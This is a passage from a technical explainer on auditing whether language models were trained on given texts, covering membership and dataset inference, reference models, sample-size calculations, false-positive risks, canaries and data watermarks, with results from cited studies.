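| None | Zlib ratio | 0.517 | 1.2% |
| None | Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| None | Min-K%++ | 0.559 | 1.5% |
| None | Surprise | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | Reference ratio | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| AI2 run with a different seed | Reference ratio | 0.745 | 3.7% |
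| Twin | Reference ratio | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Twin | Standardized ratio | 0.778 | 8.8% |

Without a reference model, the scores mostly measure how hard a document is to predict, so they barely distinguish the two halves of a pair when both are equally hard. A good reference model helps a great deal. AI2's run with another seed works almost as well as the twin, which no real auditor would have. But that run used exactly the same data mixture, and an auditor who had to reconstruct the mixture from a vague public summary would probably get a worse reference.

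Even the twin identifies only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The scores of documents left out of training also shifted, by 0.0243 nats on average with a standard deviation of 0.0286. Membership therefore raises a document's score by less than the ordinary variation among non-members, so a threshold that excludes 99% of non-members also excludes nearly all members. The standardized ratio does better because it divides each document's ratio by an estimate of that document's token-level noise, but it still misses more than 90% of members.

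When members are rare, most flagged documents will be non-members, as in the earlier screening example. The plain ratio's precision (the share of flagged documents that are members) is only 0.8% if 0.2% of the candidates are members, 17% if 5% are, and 79% if half are. The same weak signal can detect training on a whole collection, given about a dozen well-matched pairs and a reference as good as the twin.

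A developer accused of training on a single document can also argue that the test flags similar documents that weren't in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that, in image classifiers, tests that correctly flag a member also tend to flag non-members that resemble it. The false-positive rate on these lookalikes could be thousands of times the advertised rate. They imagine a trial in which the auditor presents a list of flagged records, and the developer responds with similar records that appeared after training and that the same test also flags. The gains of the untouched arXiv papers suggest that this defence could also work for language models. An auditor can prepare for it by measuring the false-positive rate on close lookalikes from the start.

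### Why posts are easier to detect than papers

The figures so far use one threshold for every kind of document. In practice, arXiv non-members determine that threshold because they score highest, which makes it higher than posts and encyclopedia pages need. Banaei and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each group. With the twin as reference, the plain ratio then detected 52.0% of StackExchange posts, 12.7% and 8.5% of two groups of Wikipedia pages, and 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

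Posts are easier to classify than papers because their scores vary less. One exposure had a similar effect on both, adding 0.0251 nats per token to a post's score and 0.0232 to a paper's, yet the AUC was 0.962 for posts and 0.718 for papers. If scores follow bell curves of equal width for members and non-members, those AUCs imply a standard deviation of about 0.010 nats for posts and 0.028 for papers. StackExchange posts are short and often formulaic, and those left out of training gained only 0.0066 nats, so a member's extra gain is easy to see. Papers vary much more in how much training on other papers changes their scores.

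Scoring the first 16 tokens of a paper gives an AUC of 0.587, and scoring the first 4,096 raises it to 0.726. Scoring the rest of the paper adds only 0.003. Using more tokens averages out the noise between tokens, but that noise makes up just 9% of the variance for papers. The remainder comes from differences between papers, which more text from the same paper cannot remove.

The mix of added text may explain part of this contrast. About 90% of the added tokens were arXiv text, so the papers had far more related material to disturb their scores than the posts did. The difference might be smaller if most of the added text were forum posts.

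### Repeated exposure

For arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues varied the number of copies in the training data:

| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Standardized effect | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 79% |

The effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies up to 32, where it reaches 0.7258 nats. From one copy to eight, the effect becomes seven times as large, while the standard deviation less than doubles, from about 0.038 to 0.072 nats. These standard deviations are calculated by dividing the effect by the standardized effect. Most members move past the threshold somewhere between four and eight copies.

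The detection rates are rough, because each repeated group had only about 100 pairs and one or two non-members set the threshold. Even with eight copies, precision is only 13% when 0.2% of the documents tested are members. But repetition strongly affects who can use these tests. A widely reposted article is much more likely to be detectable than a page that exists in one place, unless the developer removed duplicates before training.

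### The same paper in another format

A declared corpus may contain a paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up text used to typeset it, while the auditor has only the PDF. Banaei and colleagues tested this case with 278 pairs of papers. In their first attempt, they trained on the LaTeX version of one paper in each pair and compared it with the PDF version of the other. This failed because LaTeX and PDF text look different, so the twin's scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84 even though it had trained on neither.

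They then scored both papers of each pair in the same format, using 271 pairs. The twin's AUC dropped to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF, as it should in a fair comparison. Training on the LaTeX version still raised the probability of the PDF version, but only 0.35 times as much as it raised the probability of the LaTeX version. This estimate is loose, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.53.

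A likely reason is that training raises the probability of particular tokens after particular other tokens. Conversion to PDF leaves ordinary sentences mostly intact but turns equations, citations and section commands into quite different strings, which also changes the context for the words that follow. An auditor who doesn't know which format the developer used could score several versions of each document and keep the highest result, but would have to do the same for the non-members, or the suspect documents would get more chances to score well.

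### Attacks with many reference models

The OLMo 2 experiment used one very good reference model at a time. The other way to strengthen a test is to use many reference models, as LiRA does. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on text from the web corpus C4. They gave each model a random half of a fixed pool of documents. Every document was therefore a member for about half the models and a non-member for the rest, so members and non-members had no differences in date or source that could bias the test.

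LiRA's AUC rose with more reference models, but the gains eventually became small. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC was 0.594 with 4 reference models and 0.678 with 64, and going from 128 to 256 improved it by just 0.2%. Among models of all sizes trained for a single pass over a standard amount of data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The largest model, with about a billion, scored 0.553. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked most likely to be in the 140-million-weight model's training data, 287 were not in it.

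Repeated training on the same data made the test stronger here too. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-weight model for one pass over a full dataset, the test's AUC was 0.620. When they trained it for two passes over half the data, which takes the same amount of computing, the AUC was 0.744. For the 140-million-weight model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in this setting. The bound is practical rather than mathematical, since nobody has proved that LiRA makes the best possible use of the model's outputs. The twin's AUC of 0.767 does not contradict it, because the twin shared nearly all its training data with the model under test, while LiRA's reference models each trained on a different random half. Cost is the more immediate obstacle for an auditor, since hardly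 anyone could afford to pretrain 128 copies of a large commercial model to check one novel.

### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialized dataset, can leave a far stronger trace than pretraining. The dataset may contain thousands of documents instead of billions, and developers often train on it several times. If the developer started from a published model, the auditor can also use that model as an excellent reference.

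Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use this base model in a score that looks only at the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Let $E$ be the positions where its top guess is not the actual token, and let $\delta_t$ be the token's log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus that under the base model. The score divides the total of the increases by the total of the decreases:

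$$\text{EZ}(x) = \frac{\sum_{t\in E}\max(\delta_t, 0)}{\sum_{t\in E}\lvert\min(\delta_t, 0)\rvert}$$

If the changes at three such positions are +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3, the score is 3. The score uses errors because a training step pushes the correct token's raw score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while one at 0.05 gets 0.95. Non-members get no direct push, so members and non-members differ most where the model is still wrong.

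Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on news articles from the XSum dataset and tested them on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. The table gives the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
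|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The detection rates in the left column are far higher than any for pretraining data. Repetition does not fully explain the difference, because in a smaller test on GPT-2 XL, 54.1% of members were detectable after one pass over the data. The right column suggests that detection depends heavily on the developer's choices, although the researchers tried only one LoRA configuration.

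Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, show why a plain average loses some of this signal. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on 10,000 educational texts. Loss fell by 0.393 nats per token for members and by 0.331 for non-members, so most of the improvement came from learning the subject and style. The biggest improvements were on specialist terms that occur throughout the dataset. These terms dominate the average but reveal almost nothing about membership. Their method instead slides short windows along the text and counts how many favour membership, so one extreme token can affect only the few windows that contain it. Across eleven datasets, this method caught 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method.

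An auditor can also train a classifier to find the pattern. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten transformers on three collections of text, which gave them as many labelled members and non-members as they wanted. Their classifier compares the outputs of the fine-tuned and base models token by token. It reached an average AUC of 0.908 on transformers it wasn't trained on, and between 0.936 and 0.972 on three models with quite different architectures, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on how a model computes its outputs.

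Data from late stages of training is not always easy to detect. Shi and colleagues tested finished OLMo 2 models, without a base model for comparison, on data from each stage of training. Among the scores that worked reasonably well, the average AUC was 0.58 for pretraining data, 0.75 for mid-training data and 0.65 for post-training data. Three sets of purpose-written mathematics problems and solutions accounted for most of the difference. They averaged 0.86, against 0.59 for everything else, and without them the averages for the three stages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. One set of conversations used for preference tuning had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level.

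## Testing a collection against comparable unseen text

A newspaper or scientific publisher usually wants to test many texts at once, so dataset inference is more useful to it than a test of single documents. The hard part is finding unseen texts similar enough to the suspect collection.

### Why pooling works

Suppose that training on a text raises its score by an average of $\mu$ relative to its partner in a matched pair, and that this difference has a standard deviation of $s$ across pairs. Averaging over $n$ pairs keeps the difference at about $\mu$ but reduces the noise to about $s/\sqrt{n}$. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, $\mu$ was 0.0221 nats per token and $s$ was 0.0309, so the noise in a single pair is larger than the effect. With 20 pairs, the noise falls to 0.0069 nats per token, less than a third of the effect.

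The researchers also drew random groups of members and of non-members and compared their mean scores. With the twin (AI2's run on the same data without the added documents) as the reference model, the AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of 10 and 0.990 for groups of 20. With a poorer reference, the checkpoint from before mid-training, the AUC was only 0.771 for groups of 10.

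Pooling helps little when there is almost no signal in single paragraphs. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia models on the Pile without a reference model. Whole collections had AUCs between 0.5 and 0.65 when single paragraphs had an AUC of 0.51, and between 0.6 and 0.9 when paragraphs had 0.53. With 500 documents per collection, the model with 6.9 billion weights had average AUCs of 0.94 for arXiv papers, 0.84 for Wikipedia pages and 0.71 for Hacker News threads, but 0.50 for GitHub code. The Hacker News figure also varied widely between random seeds.

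### Dataset inference step by step

The standard version of the test for language models comes from Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They imagine a dispute between an author and a developer, which a trusted arbiter settles by running the test:

1. The author supplies a suspect set, such as passages from a published book, and a held-out set of similar texts that nobody else has seen, such as unpublished drafts.
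2. The arbiter randomly splits each set into two halves, A and B.
3. For each text in the A halves, the arbiter computes 52 membership scores. These include the loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio, comparisons with reference models, and the change in loss after small edits such as typos or swapped synonyms.
4. The arbiter fits a linear model that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts from these scores.
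5. The arbiter applies the fitted model to the B halves, which gives one number per text, and uses a one-sided t-test to check whether the suspect texts have a lower average than chance would explain.

The test combines scores in a linear model because no single score worked on every kind of text. Swapping synonyms, for instance, did well on philosophy papers but worse than guessing on medical abstracts. The split into halves is needed because a model with 52 adjustable weights will always find some difference between two sets of texts, even if they were sorted at random. Accidental patterns in the A halves should not recur in the B halves.

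Maini and colleagues repeat the whole procedure with ten random splits and combine the p-values:

$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10} (1 - p_i)$$

The splits reuse the same texts, so the ten p-values are not independent. The formula is still safe because the combined p-value is never smaller than the largest of the ten. For example, ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096.

In 2024, Maini and colleagues tested whether a Pythia model with 12 billion weights had trained on 20 subsets of the Pile, comparing 1,000 texts from the training portion of each subset with 1,000 from its validation portion. All 20 p-values were below 0.1, and about 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. When they compared two halves of the validation data, neither of which the model had trained on, no p-value fell below 0.1.

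But a threshold of 0.1 is lax for an accusation, and 20 comparisons without a false positive are compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 14%. The Pile's creators also set its validation texts aside at random, an advantage few authors can offer. The method worked well under these favourable conditions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested it on four Pile subsets and four sizes of Pythia, with 2,000 texts per set. It gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases, and all four errors were failures to detect training on ordinary web pages.

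### How many pairs a test needs

An auditor with matched pairs can work out in advance how many are necessary. If $\bar{D}$ is the average difference in score between the suspect text and its partner, the test statistic described earlier is

$$Z = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\bar{D}}{s}$$

If the developer did not use the collection and the pairs are well matched, $Z$ roughly follows a standard bell curve, which exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. An auditor testing at the 5% level therefore concludes that the developer used the collection when $Z$ exceeds 1.645. If the developer did use it, the curve centres on $d\sqrt{n}$ instead of zero, where $d = \mu/s$ is the standardized effect.

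The auditor wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting real use. A value from a standard bell curve falls more than 0.842 below the centre 20% of the time, so the centre has to lie 0.842 above the threshold:

$$d\sqrt{n} = 1.645 + 0.842 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

With the twin as reference, $d$ is 0.71 and the formula gives 12.3, so the auditor needs 13 pairs. With the checkpoint from before mid-training, $d$ is 0.27 and the formula gives 85. The table compares these results with the numbers that Banaei and colleagues report.

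| Reference model | Standardized effect | Pairs from the formula | Pairs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 0.71 | 13 | 13 |
| AI2 run with a different seed | 0.68 | 14 | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.27 | 85 | 87 |

The small discrepancy in the last row comes from rounding, because an effect of 0.267 gives 87. The researchers also checked the first row by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their data, and the test detected training in 81% of the draws.

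The run with a different seed does almost as well as the twin because the order of the training data matters little. On documents that neither run had seen, the scores from two such runs differed by 0.0001 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. Each pair contains two documents, so this variation adds $2 \times 0.0075^2 \approx 0.00011$ to a variance of $0.0309^2 \approx 0.00095$. A 12% increase in variance raises the standard deviation by about 6%, which lowers $d$ from 0.71 to 0.68 and requires one extra pair.

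The earlier checkpoint is a worse reference because the model was then trained on another 50 billion tokens, which improved its predictions for some documents far more than for others. If the average effect is still about 0.022 nats, a $d$ of 0.27 implies a standard deviation of about 0.08, more than twice as large as with the twin.

These counts allow a false-positive rate of 5%, which is fairly lenient. An auditor who wants a rate of one in a million has to replace 1.645 with 4.753, which raises the requirement to 63 pairs with the twin and 430 with the earlier checkpoint. Both figures assume that the bell curve is accurate far out in its tail.

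If the developer used only a fraction $q$ of the texts in a collection, the average effect shrinks to about $qd$, and the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of $1/q^2$. With the twin, an auditor would need about 50 pairs if the developer used half the collection and more than 1,200 if it used a tenth. Puerto and colleagues found the same weakness in a fine-tuned model. Their test still recognized collections of questions in which 20% were non-members, but when half were non-members, it recognized them only half the time.

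### Unseen texts from a familiar domain

All of these calculations are valid only if the suspect texts and their partners would score alike had the developer used neither. Otherwise, the test can fail badly. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on the added documents raised the scores of unseen arXiv papers by 0.0355 nats per token more than those of unseen StackExchange posts. That difference between two groups of non-members is larger than the 0.0232 nats that a paper gained from being included in the training data.

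Banaei and colleagues applied the collection test to 13 unseen arXiv papers, using unseen StackExchange posts as the comparison text. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

A reference model does not prevent this mistake. The twin had not trained on the added arXiv papers, so the general improvement on arXiv text shows up as a difference between the two models, just as membership does. Comparing the collection with other arXiv papers that the model has not seen removes this effect.

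Nor does it help to test more texts. Suppose the suspect texts would score higher than their partners by $b$ standard deviations even if the developer had used neither. The false-positive rate is then

$$\Phi\big(b\sqrt{n} - 1.645\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. With perfect matching, $b$ is zero and the rate is 5%. With a mismatch of just 0.1, it rises to 26% for 100 pairs and 94% for 1,000.

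Mismatches this small are easy to overlook. Many benchmarks have separate training and test questions that seem comparable. Zarzecki and colleagues applied dataset inference to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. AI2 had not trained OLMo 2 on either benchmark's training questions, but dataset inference wrongly indicated that it had, for both benchmarks and all three model sizes. Each benchmark's training and test questions probably differ slightly in difficulty or style.

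The test can also miss data that a model was trained on. It failed to detect the training questions of a medical licensing exam in any of seven medical models. The three detection methods that Zarzecki and colleagues tried gave 201 correct verdicts out of 335.

Dataset inference can give false positives even when the texts being compared come from a random split of one person's writing. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of them. They then compared two groups of the remaining posts, neither of which was in the model's training data. Dataset inference wrongly indicated training in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

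The likely cause is the sampling of between 5 and 25 passages from each post. Passages from one post share a topic and vocabulary, so 25 of them carry much less information than 25 separate posts, but the t-test treats them as independent. An auditor can avoid this by combining the passages into one score per post. This leaves far fewer data points, which more accurately reflects how much evidence there is.

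### Can an outsider know the false-positive rate?

Better matching may not be enough. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can put a limit on the false-positive rate of such a test for a production model. The rate they have in mind is

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\big]$$

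Here $x$ is the suspect text or collection, $D_0$ is the developer's training data without $x$, and $f$ is a model trained on $D_0$. $T$ is the test statistic, and $S$ is the range of values that leads to an accusation. To estimate the false positive rate directly, an auditor would have to train many models on $D_0$. An outsider doesn't know what $D_0$ contains and couldn't afford to train that many models.

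Auditors usually measure how often the one model they have triggers the test on other texts it never saw. This rate can be unrelated to the true false-positive rate, which is how often the test would accuse models that were not trained on the text in question. Zhang and colleagues give an example. Suppose a model not trained on $x$ gives it a loss of either 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on randomness in training, and gives every other unseen text a loss of 1. A test that accuses the model when the loss is below 0.5 has a true false-positive rate of 50%, but an auditor who tries it on the other texts will measure 0%.

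Chance variation between training runs seems to matter much less than this in practice. In two OLMo 2 runs with different seeds, an unseen document's scores typically differed by a third of the effect of training on a document once, and the differences nearly cancelled out over many documents. But those runs used identical data, and a more serious problem is that an outside auditor doesn't know what data the model was trained on. A developer accused of using a publisher's journals can reply that it trained on thousands of similar papers from elsewhere, and the arXiv result shows that training on such papers would raise the journals' scores too.

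Maini and colleagues suggested that an author could use unpublished drafts as the held-out set. But a final version is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might predict it better without having trained on it. A more fundamental problem is that publishing a text changes what other people write, and the developer may train on their writing.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, so that the books could just as easily have been about Leo Osborne, and a developer trains a model on data with every excerpt of the books removed. The model will probably still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a copy with "Leo Osborne" in place of "Harry Potter", because its training data still contains many reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would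 require rewriting all of those pages for Leo Osborne and retraining the model.

This objection is stronger the more widely people discussed the text. It is very strong for a bestseller, or for a news report that hundreds of websites repeated, but much weaker for an obscure technical manual that nobody quoted, because the model could hardly have learned the manual's wording from anything but the manual itself.

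Instead of using drafts, a tester can compare texts published just before the model's training cutoff with texts published just after it. The two sets should be well matched if the source publishes steadily. But if the developer copied the source a year before the cutoff, the test would examine only texts the developer never had and miss the older ones used in training. Stated cutoff dates can also be wrong, and later training may include newer text.

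Puerto and colleagues explicitly reject Zhang and colleagues' conclusion for fine-tuning data. On a model fine-tuned to answer questions with step-by-step reasoning, their test reached an AUC of 0.79 for single questions and 0.99 for sets of 20, which they consider strong enough for court. A high AUC does not answer Zhang and colleagues' objection, because Puerto and colleagues knew which questions were in the training data and could compare them with similar questions that were not. The objection is still weaker for fine-tuning data because fine-tuning takes relatively little compute. An auditor who has the base model can fine-tune many copies without the disputed texts and measure how often the test wrongly flags those texts, but would still have to guess the rest of the developer's fine-tuning data.

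### Synthetic held-out text

When authors lack suitable unseen text, a language model might be able to write some. Zhao and colleagues cut the suspect texts into snippets of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a generator on some of them. They split each remaining snippet into an opening and an ending, and the generator writes a new ending for each opening. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated ones the held-out set.

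The synthetic endings have to be hard to tell from the real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the texts, a small classifier could separate real from synthetic text with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". With the fine-tuned generator, the AUC fell to 0.52.

Even that small difference caused false positives, so they added a correction. They train two classifiers to tell real endings from invented ones. One sees only the text, while the other also sees membership scores from the audited model. If the developer never trained on the texts, the scores should not help, so the test is whether the second classifier does significantly better than the first.

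On the blog posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it had not. On 16 subsets of the Pile, all the p-values were below 0.05 for training data and above 0.05 for unseen data. But four of the 16 unseen sets had p-values of only 0.06 to 0.09, which would count as false positives at the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues used.

The method also needs a lot of text. When Zarzecki and colleagues gave it 2,000 texts per set, roughly the size of a benchmark, only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct, which is worse than chance. On Hacker News, it flagged the unseen texts and missed the ones in the training data at all four model sizes. The generator had too little text to learn from, and the text-only classifier could spot the generated endings with AUCs of about 0.8 to 0.9.

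Zarzecki and colleagues then used held-out sets that Zhao and colleagues had released, which came from a generator trained on nearly the full subsets. Correct verdicts rose to 23 of 32, and all nine errors were missed detections. A newspaper archive might be large enough for this approach, but a single novel probably isn't.

Synthetic text also only partly answers Zhang and colleagues' objection. If other websites quoted the real ending, the model may assign it a high probability without having trained on the source. The real ending might also give the correct date of a battle where the invented one gives a plausible but wrong date. A small text classifier couldn't identify the correct date, but a large model that had learned it elsewhere would assign the real ending a higher probability. The membership scores would then improve the second classifier even though the developer had never used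 the text.

### Random assignment and careful matching

A coin toss before training, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, deals with the objection much more directly, because everything else in the training data is already fixed. If training on a document had no effect, the test result would be equally likely to favour either document in each pair, however strange the model or the texts. An auditor can therefore calculate the false-positive rate from the coin tosses alone. With 13 pairs, for example, the chance that every result would favour the member by luck is 1 in 8,192.

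This only works if someone tosses the coins before training and controls what goes into the data. An author acting alone can only randomize publication, by writing two comparable articles and tossing a coin to decide which one to post. A positive result would then show that the model learned something because the article was posted, but not whether the developer trained on the article itself or on someone else's summary of it.

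An auditor who arrives after training can only choose partners that seem comparable. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, work out what such an auditor can still guarantee. They compare each suspect document with $m$ calibration documents known to be non-members, and set

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration documents that score at least as high}}{m + 1}$$

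The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the suspect document is also a non-member, swapping its score with a calibration document's score does not change the joint distribution of the scores. Under this assumption, the p-value is valid for any scoring rule and any number of documents, and the scores don't need to follow a normal distribution or be independent of each other. With 99 calibration documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

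To test the whole collection, the auditor repeatedly reshuffles the labels "suspect" and "calibration" and checks whether the real labels separate the scores unusually well compared with the shuffled ones. Any difference between the two groups can produce a positive result, including greater variation or lower scores among the suspect texts, so the auditor still has to check that the difference points towards membership.

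Niu and colleagues also prove that when exchangeability holds only approximately, a test at level $\alpha$ has a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the most that the true probability of any outcome can differ from its probability under perfect exchangeability. Because $\delta$ covers all the scores together, it can grow with the size of the collection. For the mismatch of 0.1 standard deviations discussed earlier, it can reach about 0.38 with 100 pairs and 0.89 with 1,000. Zhang and colleagues' complaint applies to this bound too, because an outsider has no way to measure $\delta$.

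The same framework can produce a list of suspicious documents, which a publisher would want to take to court, while limiting the expected share of false entries. Judging by the OLMo 2 data, such lists will often be nearly empty. Banaei and colleagues tried to name individual members while keeping the expected share of false entries to at most 5%. Using the plain reference ratio with the twin and a single threshold, they could name none, even when half the candidates were members. With the standardized ratio, they named about 54 of 4,832. There may therefore be strong evidence that a developer used a collection without good evidence about any particular document in it.

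### When the developer cooperates

A cooperative developer can supply much of what an outsider lacks, most easily by reserving a random part of each data source before training and never using it. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, ask developers to do this routinely. The reserved sets would not have to be very large. At a p-value threshold of 0.01, their tests of four audio models needed between 20 and 900 samples, with the smallest number for a model trained on only 46,000 clips.

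The developer can also tell the auditor which documents in a small set it trained on, so that the auditor can fit a scoring rule to that model, as Niu and colleagues suggest. With more money, the developer can repeat a stage of training on the same data without the disputed texts, which would give the auditor an excellent reference model. This would also answer much of the objection about unknown training data, because the new model would have been trained on the same related papers, reviews and quotations as the original.

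All of this help comes from the party under investigation, which may have reason to cheat. A developer that denies using a collection could supply "unseen" comparison texts that it had secretly trained on. Those texts would also score high, which would shrink or erase the difference the auditor is looking for. Choosing unusually predictable comparison texts would have the same effect. The auditor should therefore draw the reserved texts at random before training starts and keep a record of them.

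Holding back a random sample of a dataset works best when a developer wants to prove it used the data. The auditor keeps the sample, the developer trains on the rest, and the rest should then score higher than the sample. This is less useful when a developer denies ever having had the data, since nobody would have set a sample aside before training. The auditor then has to find comparison texts elsewhere, or ask for a training run without the disputed collection and check that the developer left it out.

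## Tests with a known error rate: canaries, watermarks and data order

Choosing at random which texts to train on gives a collection test a false-positive rate that anyone can calculate, but most data owners can't control what a developer trains on. They can instead randomize the text itself by adding a random string, called a canary, before publishing it. An auditor later checks whether the model gives that string a higher probability than other strings the owner was equally likely to have drawn.

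### Why a random draw fixes the error rate

Suppose the owner draws the canary $x$ uniformly from a set of $N$ candidate strings. Once the model $f$ is finished, the auditor scores all $N$ candidates. A candidate's rank is the number of candidates, itself included, that score at least as high. The auditor concludes that the model learned from the canary if the canary's rank is $k$ or better. Zhang and colleagues prove that this test's false-positive rate is at most $k/N$, though they argue that no one can bound the rate for an ordinary membership test.

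To see why, first hold the model fixed. At most $k$ of the $N$ candidates can have a rank of $k$ or better, and ties can only lower that number. If the model did not learn from the canary, the owner's draw is independent of the model, so each candidate is equally likely to be the canary. Therefore

$$\Pr\big[\text{rank}(x) \le k \mid f\big] = \frac{\text{number of candidates with rank} \le k}{N} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

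The bound is the same for every model, so it still holds after averaging over all the models that the developer might have trained:

$$\text{FPR} = \mathbb{E}_f\Big[\Pr\big[\text{rank}(x) \le k \mid f\big]\Big] \le \frac{k}{N}$$

The proof requires no assumptions about the training data, the architecture or the scoring rule. No retraining is needed, because the randomness comes from the owner's draw rather than the training run. If the model behaves oddly on a few strings, that affects the result only if the owner happens to draw one of them, which is unlikely.

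The proof requires the canary to be drawn uniformly at random and independently of the model. Harry Potter's name would fail the second condition even if J.K. Rowling had drawn it from a list, because so many other people wrote about him. Nobody writes about a meaningless string, especially one in a part of a web page's code that browsers don't display. But a site that copies the whole page also copies the canary, so a positive result shows only that the model learned from some copy of the page, which may not be the owner's.

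### A nine-digit identifier

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. There are a billion possible identifiers. If an article's identifier ranks 2,000th among them, the p-value is 2,000 divided by a billion, or 0.000002. If it ranks 300 millionth, the p-value is 0.3, which is too high to support the publisher's claim.

Scoring a billion strings would take a lot of compute, but the auditor can score a random sample of alternatives instead and calculate the p-value as Niu and colleagues do with calibration documents. With 9,999 alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.

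Sometimes the auditor can bound the p-value without comparing the real identifier with alternatives. After the same opening text, the probabilities of all $N$ possible identifiers add up to at most 1, so no more than $1/q$ of them can have a probability of $q$ or higher. If the model gives the real identifier a probability of $q$, its p-value is at most $1/(qN)$. With a billion possible identifiers, a probability of one in 10,000 gives a p-value of at most 0.00001. A model with no information about the identifier would typically give it a probability of about one in a billion.

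A single exposure will rarely raise the probability that much, so the publisher should pool many articles. If 1,000 articles each carry their own identifier and the model learned from none of them, each identifier has at most an even chance of ranking in the top half. These chances are independent because the publisher drew each identifier separately. If 570 identifiers rank in the top half, the p-value is about 0.000005.

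The publisher could also put one identifier in all 1,000 articles. The model would memorize it far better, but the developer could more easily spot and delete it.

### Random strings already in the data

Some texts contain random strings that can serve as canaries, although nobody intended them to. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptographic hashes (random-looking strings of fixed length computed from a file), shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. The Pile and Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, contain tens of thousands of these identifiers. Because the format of each type is public, an auditor can generate as many new ones as needed.

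For each real identifier, the researchers generated 127 fresh ones and ranked all 128 with a classifier that combines several membership scores. If the model never saw the real ones, their ranks should be spread evenly. The researchers used 100 identifiers per test, on three Pythia models and one OLMo model. All 31 tests on training data gave p-values of 0.0031 or less, and all seven on unseen data gave 0.066 or more.

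Seven correct results can't rule out a false-positive rate as high as 35%, so the method's reliability depends mostly on whether the fresh strings really come from the same distribution. Rossi and colleagues found that generating them in the wrong letter case is enough to cause false positives. One of the positive results is also puzzling, because the combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001 for the largest Pythia model on StackExchange text, although none of six separate membership scores had an AUC above 0.51.

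Natural identifiers can also fail the independence condition. For example, the hash of an empty file appears in error messages on many websites, so a model may have learned it from text outside the suspect collection. An auditor should leave out any identifier that appears elsewhere.

### Watermarked data

A data watermark applies one random choice to a whole collection of documents. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024), the owner draws a secret random seed and uses it to alter every document before publication. To test a model, the owner compares its loss on this watermark with its losses on watermarks made from other seeds. The p-value is the share of other seeds with a lower loss.

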